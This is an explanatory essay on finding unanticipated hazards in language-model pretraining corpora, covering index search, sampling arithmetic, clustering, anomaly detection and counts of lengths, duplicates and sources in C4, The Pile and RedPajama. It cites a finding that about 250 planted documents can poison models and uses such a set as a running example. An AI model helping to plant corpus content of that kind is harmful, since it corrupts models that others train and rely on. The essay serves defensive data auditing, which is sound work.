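# Exploring pretraining corpora for content nobody thought to search for

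## How searching a training corpus differs from exploring it

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text on which developers first train a language model, before they tune it for use. To search a corpus, researchers type a phrase into an index and get back a count of its occurrences and the documents that contain it. To explore one, they start without a phrase, for example by sorting every document by length and asking why one length is far too common. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this in *What's In My Big Data?* with The Pile, a public corpus of about 210 million documents, and found that nearly 1% of them were exactly 8,194 characters long. The number of documents should vary smoothly with length, so about two million at a single length need an explanation. The cause was harmless in this case, because the documents came from a dataset of mathematics problems and whoever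 prepared them had cut the text to that length.

In a targeted search, the searcher specifies in advance what to look for. The simplest specification is a phrase, but it can also be a pattern (anything shaped like an email address), a list of known items such as exam questions, or a detector trained to recognise, say, abusive language. In exploratory analysis, researchers summarise a whole corpus, or a sample of it, and inspect whatever stands out, without naming the content they are after. Sorting documents by length is one example. The difference matters because a corpus can hold content that makes a model harmful or its use unlawful, and nobody can write a query for a danger they haven't thought of. It is far from obvious that exploration can reveal such dangers, since a summary may average them away and much of what stands out in web text is junk.

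### The parts of a corpus

Corpora are now far too large for a person to read. The Brown Corpus, which linguists compiled in the 1960s, held 1 million tokens, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Gigaword, from 2011, held 4 billion. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.4 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages. Reading that collection at 300 tokens a minute, without stopping, would take almost nine thousand years. mC4-en, one of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined, is larger, with 2.7 trillion tokens in 3.9 billion documents. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many training corpora derive, at about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Elazar and colleagues complain that the builders of these datasets typically describe how they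 made them but don't document what they contain.

A corpus is made up of documents, such as web pages, books and code files. They range in length from blank files to an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. In some corpora, each document is labeled with its source domain, the website it came from, such as patents.google.com. Documents with identical text are called duplicates, and those that differ only in small parts, such as pages a website generates from one template, are near-duplicates. Analysts often count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens within a document.

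Counting of this kind doesn't account for meaning. To compare texts by meaning, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or longer texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In an example from Yoneda and colleagues, "medal" and "medals" score 0.85, and "gold" and "bronze" score 0.63. An algorithm can then gather documents with close embeddings into clusters. With k-means, a common choice, the analyst sets the number of clusters but not their topics. The algorithm starts with that many centre points, assigns every document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until the clusters settle.

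### How a full-text index works

A full-text index lets a computer find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. Several corpus search tools use an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, so the five-token text "the cat saw the dog" has five suffixes. In alphabetical order, they begin at positions 2 ("cat saw the dog"), 5 ("dog"), 3 ("saw the dog"), 1 ("the cat saw the dog") and 4 ("the dog"). The suffix array is that list of positions: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other, so a search for "the" finds the block containing 1 and 4. The length of the block is the number of times the phrase occurs, and the entries are the positions where it occurs.

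To find the edge of a block, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Forty-one halvings are enough for 1.4 trillion positions. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports counting n-grams in a corpus of that size in under 20 milliseconds on average. Xu and colleagues use a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes less than half the space of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and can count a short phrase in any of their corpora within 0.4 seconds.

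Search is now fast enough that the wording of the query is a bigger obstacle than speed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool matches text exactly, including capitalization, so it can miss a passage that differs in a small detail.

The best-known measurement of this problem is Blair and Maron's (1985) *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. It studied searches of a database of almost 40,000 documents, run for two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers insisted on getting at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and paralegals revised the queries until the lawyers said they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then randomly sampled promising parts of the database that the searches had not returned, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Over 40 requests, the searches had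 found on average 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate because the sampling left out parts of the database.

The searches missed documents mostly because the lawyers and the people who wrote the documents used different words. The lawyers searched for an "accident", but people involved in it had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One device went by five names, including "trap correction", "wire warp" and "air truck", and Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing them before they ran out of time. The lawyers didn't notice the problem because they saw only the documents their queries returned, and on average 79% of those were relevant.

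Blair and Maron also calculated how likely a query is to find a relevant document. Suppose a searcher thinks of a certain word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. Searching for that word then finds the document with probability 0.42. If the query also requires a second word, which the searcher thinks of with probability 0.5 and the document contains with probability 0.6, the probability drops to 0.42 × 0.30, or about 0.13, assuming the events are independent. Yet in a large collection the searcher has to add words, because any single common word returns more than a person can read. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, found similar variation in everyday naming, with two people favouring the same term for a thing less than one time in five in each of five areas studied.

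Newer tools partly fix this. A program by Yoneda and colleagues finds matches even when they differ from the query by substitutions, insertions or deletions. Given "olympics gold medal", it lists words close to "olympics" that occur in the corpus, extends each with words close to "gold", drops the combinations that never occur, and then does the same with "medal". On FineWeb-Edu, 95% of such searches finish within 0.28 seconds, and they find copies of test questions that exact matching misses. But no measure of similarity seems likely to lead from "trap correction" to "air truck".

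Other systems don't require people to choose the phrase. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes phrases from a model's own output and looks for the longest stretches that also occur word for word in the training text. This helps with whatever the model happened to write. All of these methods still start from a given piece of text, and even the lawyers of 1985, who had trouble with their search, knew what they were looking for.

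### Where exploratory analysis comes from

Statisticians had faced a similar problem with numbers. In the mid-twentieth century they worked mainly on confirmation, which means stating a hypothesis and measuring how well the data support it. From 1962, John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Labs argued for looking at the data first, with simple counts and plots, and his 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* became the standard reference. *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022), a history based on the recollections of Tukey's students and colleagues, quotes him describing the practice as "detective work". Tukey also held that nothing beats a picture for bringing to mind "questions you had forgotten to ask". A plot of document lengths with a spike at 8,194 is one such picture.

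Tukey wanted exploration and confirmation to go on side by side, and with a corpus they naturally do. The spike in document lengths is only a lead, so someone has to open the documents, work out what they are, and then perhaps run an ordinary search to see how many more exist at other lengths.

Text retrieval researchers reached the idea by a different route. In *Supporting Exploratory Search*, White, Kules and colleagues (2006) asked how people would find classical music they might enjoy, and what they would type, if they do not know what Beethoven or Berlioz sound like. In the same journal issue, Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, distinguished lookup from learning and investigating. Lookup suits a person who wants a fact or a known item and can specify it precisely. People who are learning or investigating try something, browse, compare and revise, and investigators in particular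 worry more about missing relevant material than about having to go through irrelevant material. Marchionini's exploratory search therefore combines querying with browsing and keeps a person involved throughout. One of his tools showed at a glance how many items fell under each category of a collection, but could handle only tens of thousands of items, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than the documents in mC4-en.

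Kolias, Anagnostopoulos and Kayafas (2014), in *Exploratory Analysis of a Terabyte Scale Web Corpus*, explored Common Crawl well before anyone trained today's language models on it. The 2012 crawl held almost 4 billion pages. Using 50 machines, they processed 177 million files and tallied page size, language, age, links and other properties. Some results were odd. No Asian language appeared among the ten most common, a few pages had a negative age, and 68% of websites seemed to consist of a single page. They left the language result for further study and attributed the single-page websites to their sample, since the other pages of those sites were probably in the 96% of the crawl they had not processed. An analyst can't tell from a summary alone whether an anomaly comes from the corpus or from how it was sampled.

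Peter Huber, a statistician whom Friendly consulted, doubts that Tukey's approach survives at this scale. He thinks data scientists now handle datasets too massive to explore and leave the task to "blind batch processing". He has a point, but the processing has become less blind. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built a system at Anthropic with the stated aim of finding "unknown unknowns", and they cite Marchionini for the approach. A language model summarises conversations between users and the company's chatbot, k-means clusters the summaries, a model gives each cluster a title, and analysts browse the result. The analysts came across a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

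A Clio run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, The Pile would cost around $100,000 if each document took no more work than a conversation. However, chat logs are not pretraining text, and spam was a familiar form of abuse before Clio existed, so the episode is better evidence that the method is practical than that it can reveal a new kind of danger.

### Known, suspected and unimagined content

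Whether something counts as a discovery depends on what people had in mind beforehand. At one end, people search for content they already know of. Xu and colleagues, for example, searched for questions from 24 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty.

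Researchers can also know about a type of content and not search for it. Elazar and colleagues adopted a definition of personal information that covers names, social security numbers and biometric records, but wrote search patterns only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of devices on the internet).

People suspect other content only in general terms. A developer may worry that an outsider has planted text in the corpus to change the model's behaviour, but have no idea of its wording, its language or the website it is on. Elazar and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with machine-generated text. They expected that unusual peaks in document length might reveal it. In C4, another web corpus, they traced the peaks to pages from a reverse phone lookup site, all generated from one template, each with a different phone number.

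Finally, there is some content that nobody has thought of. The truncated mathematics problems in The Pile are close to a harmless example. People knew about the dataset itself, but it is hard to imagine anyone searching for documents of 8,194 characters.

An unknown hazard is content that could make a model harmful or unlawful to use, and that nobody had thought to look for. Social security numbers don't qualify, even if nobody has counted them, because people already know to look for them. Planted text whose wording is unknown is a borderline case. An analyst can't search for it directly, so finding it is much like finding an unknown hazard, except that the analyst already knows what kind of problem to recognise. Finding it is good evidence that exploration works, but weaker than finding something nobody had thought of.

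Hindsight can make a targeted search seem as effective as exploration, because anyone can write a query that retrieves a document once it has been found. Blair and Maron compared this reasoning to selling a customer a combination lock and then saying that finding the combination is the customer's problem.

The hazards include private data, illegal or copyrighted material, knowledge that helps people do serious harm, text from which a model may learn bad behaviour, and deliberate manipulation of the corpus. Since these kinds of hazard already have names, many discoveries will be familiar dangers in unexpected places or forms. Content that fits none of these kinds would be more surprising, and a reader might well not recognise the danger.

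Several kinds of evidence can help show whether exploration finds unknown hazards. Statistical theory gives the probability that a sample includes at least one document of a rare kind. Counts over whole corpora have already revealed oddities in length, repetition and source, and sorting by topic can reveal oddities in subject matter. Neither method can show how much it missed, because no one has a complete list of what a real corpus contains. Experimenters therefore plant content in a dataset and check whether a method finds it without a description of it. Trained models provide indirect evidence, since odd content in a corpus can leave traces in them. The last test is to compare the hazards people found in real corpora by exploring with those they found by deliberately searching for them.

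## How rare a kind of content can be before exploration misses it

Exploration usually ends with someone reading documents drawn at random, from a cluster or from a list of oddities. Their chance of finding a given kind of content depends on its prevalence, the share of documents that are of that kind. Elazar and colleagues count 364,868,892 documents in the web corpus C4. If 250 of them are of one harmful kind, its prevalence is about one in 1.46 million. Even 250 documents can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) report experiments in which about 250 malicious documents could affect models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much text the models trained on.

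### Reading at random

Call the prevalence p. A document drawn at random is of some other kind with probability 1 − p, and n random documents are all of other kinds with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one document of the kind is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 10,000 documents from C4 has about a 0.7% chance of including at least one of the 250 documents. The chance rises to 6.6% for a sample of 100,000 and about 50% for a million.

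The sample size n that gives a 95% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so n has to be about 3/p. For the 250 harmful documents, that means reading about 4.4 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus. If the corpus grows while the number of harmful documents stays at 250, the sample has to grow in proportion, reaching 47 million for the 3.9 billion documents in mC4-en.

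The average document in C4 has 421 tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about six working weeks to read 10,000 documents, and about fifty working years to read 4.4 million. A language model is much faster. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for Clio, 4.4 million documents would cost a little over $2,000 and all of C4 about $180,000, assuming a document costs no more to process than a conversation. Reading this much is therefore no longer too expensive, but the reader, human or machine, also has to recognise the content as harmful. A reader who recognises it only one time in five needs to read five times as many documents, or about 22 million. People exploring a corpus also have to ask a model to report anything strange, and then go through everything it reports.

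The 3/p rule also works backwards. If a reader has seen no case of a kind in n documents, its prevalence is below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of 3" in drug trials, where it gives an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient had. If a reader finds no case in 10,000 documents, the prevalence could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 109,000 documents in C4.

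That limit applies to a single kind of content that the reader named beforehand. A reader who is exploring hasn't named any, and so needs a limit that holds for all the unseen kinds at once. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, uses cancer figures from New Zealand to illustrate the problem. In 2006, the 58 new cases among Māori females under 30 fell into 37 of the study's 75 types of cancer. The other 38 types can still occur in that group. The traditional correction replaces the 3 in 3/n with the natural logarithm of 20k, where k is the number of possible kinds, but nobody knows k for a web corpus. Painsky derives a limit that doesn't depend on k. For 10,000 documents it is about 0.1%, so a kind of content that the reader never saw could still account for about 360,000 documents in C4.

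### Reading by cluster

The 3/p rule applies to whatever set of documents the reader samples from. A method has to produce a smaller set in which the harmful content is more common to do better than random reading.

Clustering doesn't reduce the number of documents a reader has to sample if they don't know which cluster to open, even when all the harmful documents are in the same one. If C4 is divided into 10,000 equal clusters of about 36,500 documents, and all 250 harmful documents land in one cluster, then one in 146 documents there is harmful. Reading ten documents from that cluster gives about a 6.6% chance of finding a harmful one, roughly ten thousand times the chance from reading ten documents from the whole corpus. But a reader who doesn't know which cluster it is has to read ten from each, or 100,000 in total, and 100,000 random documents also give a 6.6% chance. A 95% chance takes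 about 436 documents per cluster, or 4.4 million in total, which is about as many as random sampling requires.

So equal clusters save no reading, even when all the harmful documents fall in one cluster. Its title wouldn't help an analyst find it, because a title for these 36,500 documents would describe the harmless 99.3%. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can miss rare cases. Unequal clusters can save reading. If the algorithm puts the 250 harmful documents in a small cluster with 750 others, a random sample of ten documents from that cluster will include at least one harmful document 94% of the time. This can happen when the harmful documents closely resemble each other and little else, as near-duplicates do. Harmful documents that look like ordinary pages on many different subjects would scatter across the clusters, with one or two in each.

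### Estimating how much remains unseen

A reader can use a sample to estimate how much of the corpus consists of kinds that the sample missed. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives the standard estimate, which Good credits largely to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 100 random documents and finds 40 news stories, 30 product pages, 15 recipes, 10 forum threads, a sermon, a patent, a chess game, a bus timetable and a song. The last five are each the only document of their kind in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of such documents by the number read, which gives 5/100. About 5% of the corpus should therefore be of kinds the reader has not seen, which in C4 would be 18 million documents.

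The documents someone has read can be used to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The last document in the sample was of a new kind only if no other document in the sample is of the same kind, which is true of five of the 100. Since the order was random, the last document had a 5% chance of being one of those five, and the next document should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

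A kind with prevalence p stays unseen with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^n to the unseen share. It turns up exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)^(n−1). These contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. McAllester and Schapire show in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that, over all kinds together, the estimate is off by at most 1/n on average.

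They also recount its origin. The operators of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine had to pick three-letter sequences from a book that listed them in random order, but they tended to pick the same ones, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one he had already seen.

A single estimate can be well off even if the method is right on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 documents, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, more than 11,000 times the share of C4 that the 250 documents make up. McAllester and Schapire's upper limit, which holds with 95% confidence for any corpus, is about 9 percentage points above the estimate.

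A more precise estimate would help only so much, because it would still measure only how much content is unseen. It could be 5% both for a corpus whose unseen content is all poetry and for one whose unseen content includes the 250 harmful documents. It also wouldn't show how many kinds of content are unseen. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, point out that a small fraction of a microbial environment may consist of a vast number of species.

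Biologists can count species, but a reader of documents has to decide what counts as a kind, and the estimate of unseen content depends on that decision. A recipe that contains a dangerous instruction adds nothing to the estimate if the reader files it under "recipes". If the reader treats every document as unique, 100 documents contain 100 kinds, and the estimate is that 100% of the corpus belongs to kinds not yet seen.

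### Why unusual is not the same as harmful

Another approach is to look for unusual documents. An anomaly detection program fits a statistical model to the data and lists the items that fit it worst. Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, give the example of an astronomer with a large set of sky images. Current theories explain 99.9% of the objects well. The other 0.1% are anomalies, but 99% of those are boring, such as satellite trails or the spikes that telescope optics produce around bright stars. That leaves 0.001% of the objects worth further research.

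In C4, the most unusual 0.1% would be about 365,000 documents. If they include all 250 harmful ones, one in 1,460 is harmful, and a reviewer needs to read about 4,400 documents instead of 4.4 million for a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewer would still open more than 1,400 harmless documents on average before the first harmful one, and could easily have stopped paying attention by then. Reading all 365,000 at a minute each would take three working years.

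The saving also depends entirely on the harmful documents being unusual. If they are no more likely than other documents to be on the list, the list will most probably contain none of the 250, and reading it is no better than reading documents at random.

Documents can be unusual for harmless reasons. In *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025) studied 102 French news articles about an energy company's plan to build a research centre on a university campus. They reclustered the articles as new ones came out, using an algorithm that leaves isolated articles unclustered. On average over nine embedding models, 80% of the isolated articles later joined a cluster. The dataset is tiny, but it illustrates how an article can be unusual simply because it is early. Harmful documents can also be so common that a model fitted to the corpus scores them as normal,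 for example when thousands of pages repeat the same scam.

Exploration can also miss a small group if its items look ordinary. Pelleg and Moore draw 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 more in a small circle, then fit a model made of two elongated clouds. One cloud settles on each arm of the X. The points that fit worst are at the tips of the arms, so a program that lists the worst-fitting points first doesn't reach the circle until it has gone through the tips. Pelleg and Moore describe the points in the circle as "reasonably ordinary when analyzed on a global scale".

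Pelleg and Moore fix this by listing, for each cloud separately, the points that belong to it but fit it worst. Two of the points on the new list lie in the circle, and once an expert has labeled them, the model separates the circle from the X. They call finding such small groups rare-category detection. In each round of their full procedure, the program shows the expert a few items, the expert names the kind of each, and the program refits its model and chooses the next items. Labels for boring items are useful too, since the program can learn what satellite trails look like and show the expert other things.

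Pelleg and Moore tested this on several datasets whose classes they knew, counting the items an expert would have to label to see every class at least once. In a survey of 1.4 million sky objects, the smallest class had 24 members, and the expert would have reached it after 250 labels. A random sample of 250 objects has a 0.4% chance of including one of those 24, and raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 180,000. But on a noisy dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, choosing items at random seemed the best strategy in the long run.

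The sky survey result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The classes related to the objects' shape and size, which the 26 measurements of each object presumably reflected. No measurement of a document reflects harm so directly. The test also assumed that the expert recognises a new class from one or very few examples, which is hard when the class is a danger nobody has thought of.

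*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) describes a method that needed only a fraction of the labels that Pelleg and Moore's required. It searches for places where the data suddenly become denser, on the assumption that a rare class is tightly grouped and that the density of the ordinary data changes smoothly. Pages made from one template would probably meet that assumption, but 250 documents that each cover a different subject would not.

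### Why every summary depends on a choice of features

Clustering and anomaly detection both need a measure of how similar documents are, and similarity depends on which features someone has chosen to compare. The ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows that if all possible properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

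Three documents are enough to see why. Suppose A and B are recipes, C is a ransom note, and every possible group of them counts as a property that its members share. There are eight groups: the empty one, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The two recipes are both in two of these groups, AB and ABC. Recipe A and the ransom note also appear together in two, AC and ABC, as do B and C. With n documents there are 2^n groups, and any two documents are together in exactly a quarter of them, whatever they are about.

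The documents in AC could be the ones with an odd number of characters, even if the group looks artificial. Someone has to decide that being about cooking matters more than character count before concluding that the recipes belong together. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, places the theorem alongside Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds. Goodman called a thing grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and logic alone doesn't explain why people should expect the next one to be green.

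So no summary of a corpus is neutral. Embeddings group documents by meaning, so a recipe that contains a strange string of characters still ends up among the recipes. A tally of source domains treats all the pages of a website as the same. By choosing the features, an analyst decides which documents can stand out before looking at any of them. A sceptic could argue that exploration is then just a vaguer form of targeted search, and that it can't reveal anything its users couldn't have anticipated.

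This goes too far, because choosing a feature to measure requires knowing much less than naming the content does. Elazar and colleagues found truncated mathematics problems in The Pile by counting characters, and they did not need to have such problems in mind. A query for a phrase returns only documents with that phrase, while an unexpected peak in a count can come from documents about anything. The theorem also treats all properties as equally important, but analysts don't have to. Length, repetition and source are worth checking because many different causes, from templates to faulty processing, affect them.

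Still, the content has to leave a large enough trace in something that analysts measure. Suppose b harmless documents in a corpus share some value of a feature, such as a particular length. By chance, b varies by about its square root. If b is 100,000, the usual variation is about 316, so 250 additional documents would be hard to notice. If b is 1,000, the variation is about 32, and they would stand out. An analyst who checks thousands of values will find some large deviations by chance, and might therefore require a deviation of five times the usual variation. The 250 documents would then be noticed only if b is below 2,500 and they all have the same value. The peak in The Pile was far larger, at about two million documents.

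Some content may not show up in the usual features at all. A fluent article containing one dangerous instruction can have a normal length, a reputable source and a common subject. Measuring more features might catch it, but would also flag more harmless documents. If 100 unrelated features each flag 0.1% of C4, about 9.5% of the corpus, or 35 million documents, is flagged at least once. With enough features, nearly every document is unusual in some way, much as in Watanabe's theorem, and the analyst has to decide which oddities are worth investigating.

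## What counting sources, duplicates and document lengths revealed

Document lengths, duplicates and sources are easy to measure, and researchers have counted them across whole corpora. In the broadest such effort, Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes of text. C4, mC4-en, OSCAR and OpenWebText contain web pages. The Pile and RedPajama combine web pages with books, scientific papers and code. S2ORC and peS2o contain academic papers, The Stack contains source code, and LAION-2B-en contains 2.3 billion image captions.

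The platform combines an ordinary search index with a counting function that tallies some property of every document. Some of the sixteen analyses still look for things named in advance, such as personal data, toxic language and benchmark questions. Others tally lengths, sources, repeated documents and frequent phrases, and a person then has to notice what is odd in the results.

Tallying the document lengths in C4 took nine minutes on a machine with 224 processors and cost $1.40. Finding duplicates cost the same. Finding the most frequent 10-grams took almost nine hours and cost $83, because phrases are much harder to count.

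### How to count more things than fit in memory

To count document lengths, a program keeps a counter for each length and adds one to the matching counter for every document it reads. It can divide the corpus among many processors and add up their counts. The same method works for source domains, since even C4's 15.7 million fit in memory.

A large corpus has too many different 10-grams for each to have its own counter. Elazar and colleagues therefore use a fixed number of counters and a hash function, which turns any text into a number. For each 10-gram, the program adds one to the counter that matches its number. As a toy example, suppose the hash of a two-word phrase is its number of letters, and the text is "log in to post log in to read". "Log in" has five letters and occurs twice, so counter 5 ends at 2. "To post" and "to read" occur once each, but both have six letters, so counter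 6 also ends at 2, and the program reports two occurrences for each phrase.

Such collisions can only make a count too high. They are rare if the table is large, and they matter little for the most frequent phrases, which the program is designed to find. It keeps a running list of these phrases. When a phrase's count reaches the lowest count on the list, the program adds that phrase and may remove another.

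Collisions can still distort other results. Elazar and colleagues estimate the number of distinct tokens in a corpus by counting how many places in such a table fill up. They report 4,294,966,820 for The Stack, which is 476 short of 2^32, a natural size for a table. The table was therefore probably full, and the true number could be far higher. Their figure for mC4-en is within about 0.1% of the same limit. They do warn that these estimates are lower bounds.

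Elazar and colleagues find duplicates by computing the MD5 hash of each document's full text, a number so long that two different texts almost never share it. Suppose a corpus has six captions, of which three read "Front Cover", two read "Wall View 002" and one reads "front cover". The program finds one hash three times and another twice, so it reports two clusters of duplicates with five documents in total. The lower-case caption counts as unique because its hash is different. To check whether different texts had shared a hash, they repeated the analysis with a different random seed, and none of the more than 7 billion hashes had a different count.

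The lower-case caption illustrates a serious limit of this method, which misses shared documents when their formatting differs. For this reason, it finds no documents in common between S2ORC and peS2o, even though peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC.

### What the odd lengths turned out to be

Elazar and colleagues flagged a document length if far more documents had it than had neighbouring lengths. They then had to open some of those documents to see what they were. At the 8,194-character peak in The Pile, they recognised exercises from a published mathematics dataset. The only unusual length in OpenWebText was 100,000 characters, because its builders had split longer documents into pieces of that size.

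Most of the other peaks came from templates. C4's builders removed all exact duplicates, but the pages of the reverse phone lookup site remained. They share a length because phone numbers have the same number of digits. The Pile contains many 20-token files generated by the Unity game engine, and OSCAR has many copies of a help page for web forum software. Elazar and colleagues also found C4 pages that rearranged the same keywords over and over, probably to rank higher in search results.

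All of these are quality defects that waste training time, but it is hard to see how they could make a model dangerous. Two finds in RedPajama come closer to being hazards. One is a group of about 90,000 documents, nearly 0.01% of the corpus, that appear to be usernames or titles associated with pornography. The other is a set of placeholder pages for former pupils of various secondary schools, each with a person's name.

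The second find is more interesting because Elazar and colleagues had no search pattern for names, which have no fixed form. Counting document lengths still led them to pages about named individuals. However, they were already concerned about privacy, and a person's name and school are only mildly sensitive. Pornography is an even more familiar problem, and C4's builders had tried to filter it out years earlier.

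A length count can also miss templated pages. If the template leaves room for a paragraph of varying text, the pages spread over hundreds of lengths and may not produce a visible peak.

Finding the shortest and longest documents takes no statistical analysis. The shortest are blank. The Pile has 7,533 of them and RedPajama has 3,877, all from its collection of arXiv papers. The longest document in both corpora is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, with 28 million tokens. It comes from Books3, a large collection of books, most of them still under copyright. Elazar and colleagues list it simply as the longest document. A copyright lawyer would probably see a legal hazard in the same entry and ask how a commercial encyclopedia got into the corpus and what else Books3 contains.

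### Repeated documents and phrases

About half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en have at least one identical copy. Removing duplicates would delete a smaller share, because one copy of each document would stay. In the toy example, five of the six captions have a copy, but deleting the extra copies would remove only three. The table gives both measures for the five corpora with the most duplicates. The last column is calculated from the document and cluster counts that Elazar and colleagues report.

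| Corpus | Documents with an identical copy | Share of corpus | Share that deleting extra copies would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 139 million | 66% | 35% |
| LAION-2B-en | 1,255 million | 54% | 39% |
| RedPajama | 460 million | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR | 165 million | 38% | 34% |
| S2ORC | 3.7 million | 33% | 17% |

The Pile's figure is expected, because its builders deliberately included some sources more than once. For the other corpora, sorting the clusters of duplicates by size and reading the largest showed which text was repeated most. The most common document in OSCAR, with 1.8 million copies, is a notice that users must register before they can log in. Another 990,000 documents are requests to enable JavaScript. The most common caption in LAION-2B-en is "Front Cover", with a million copies, and RedPajama has 214,000 copies of an almost empty template for a plant name. Many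 of the duplicates are messages that websites returned in place of the page when they blocked the program collecting the data.

Sorting web addresses by number of copies exposed faults in how the data was collected. The most frequent address in LAION-2B-en is the word "UNLIKELY", which occurs 33,142 times and is probably a parsing error. In OSCAR, 234 addresses each occur exactly 100 times. Such a round number suggests a limit somewhere in the software, though Elazar and colleagues don't give a cause.

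The most common 10-gram in The Pile is a row of ten dashes. C4 contains ten question marks in a row 9 million times, ten full stops 7.2 million times and ten dashes 4.4 million times. These counts overstate how many separate places contain such runs, because the runs overlap. If each dash is a token, a line of 80 dashes counts as 71 runs of ten. Other frequent 10-grams are leftover web page code or standard phrases from blogs, such as "You can follow any responses to this entry through".

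The least frequent tokens were mostly words in other languages and letters in decorative fonts. Elazar and colleagues show a random 25 of them, and C4 alone has an estimated 759 million different tokens, so reading the sample is unlikely to turn up much else.

None of the repeated texts looks hazardous, but repetition can make a hazard worse because a model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data. The counts were useful for cleaning. The builders of Dolma, another large open corpus, used early results of this work to improve their data, and the results helped them find bugs in their deduplication program.

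### Where the text came from

The largest source in a corpus depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In C4, www.nytimes.com has the most documents, but patents.google.com has the most tokens because patents are long. Counting documents favours websites with many short pages, while a website with a few enormous pages can rank near the top by tokens. Counting by token took three and a half hours, compared with six minutes by document.

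Either list covers very little of C4. Even the New York Times supplies less than 0.05% of the documents, so the 25 largest websites together supply less than 1.25%. Half of the 15.7 million source domains contribute fewer than 1,000 tokens each. A website with 250 harmful pages would be far down the list, among millions that nobody will look at. Other corpora are more concentrated. In mC4-en, google.com supplies more than 5% of the documents, or about 200 million pages.

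A list of the largest sources can still reveal unexpected content if someone asks why a website is on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) had already ranked C4's websites by tokens and were surprised that patents.google.com came first. C4 is supposed to consist of natural English, but many patent offices around the world require applications in the national language, and Google's site machine-translates foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues therefore counted the patents by issuing office. Of about 90,700 patents, 70,489 came from the United States, but almost 9,600 came from offices that require a language other than English, including 4,554 from Japan and 2,283 from China.

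This is an upper limit on the number of machine-translated patents, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. Dodge and colleagues also found that many older patents were scans that software had converted to text, with the usual misspellings and missing words. Some of these were then machine-translated.

The 9,600 patents are about one in 38,000 of C4's documents. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 23% chance of including one, and the reader would then have to notice that it was machine-translated. The tally made the patents much easier to find because they were long and all on one website. If the same text had been spread over thousands of small sites, the ranking would not have shown it. The bad translations were also a quality problem and put nobody in danger.

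Dodge and colleagues also found text from military websites. C4 has 34 million tokens from .mil addresses, which only the US military can use, and 1.2 million from the British armed forces and Ministry of Defence. The military is an unexpected source, but these web pages were public, and counting addresses can't show whether anything on them is sensitive. To find out, someone would have to read the 58,000 American pages or search them for something specific.

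### What C4's filters had removed

Counting what a corpus contains can't show what is missing from it. Dodge and colleagues could study what was missing from C4 because they rebuilt it without one of its filters, which discarded every document containing a word from a banned list. The list was originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

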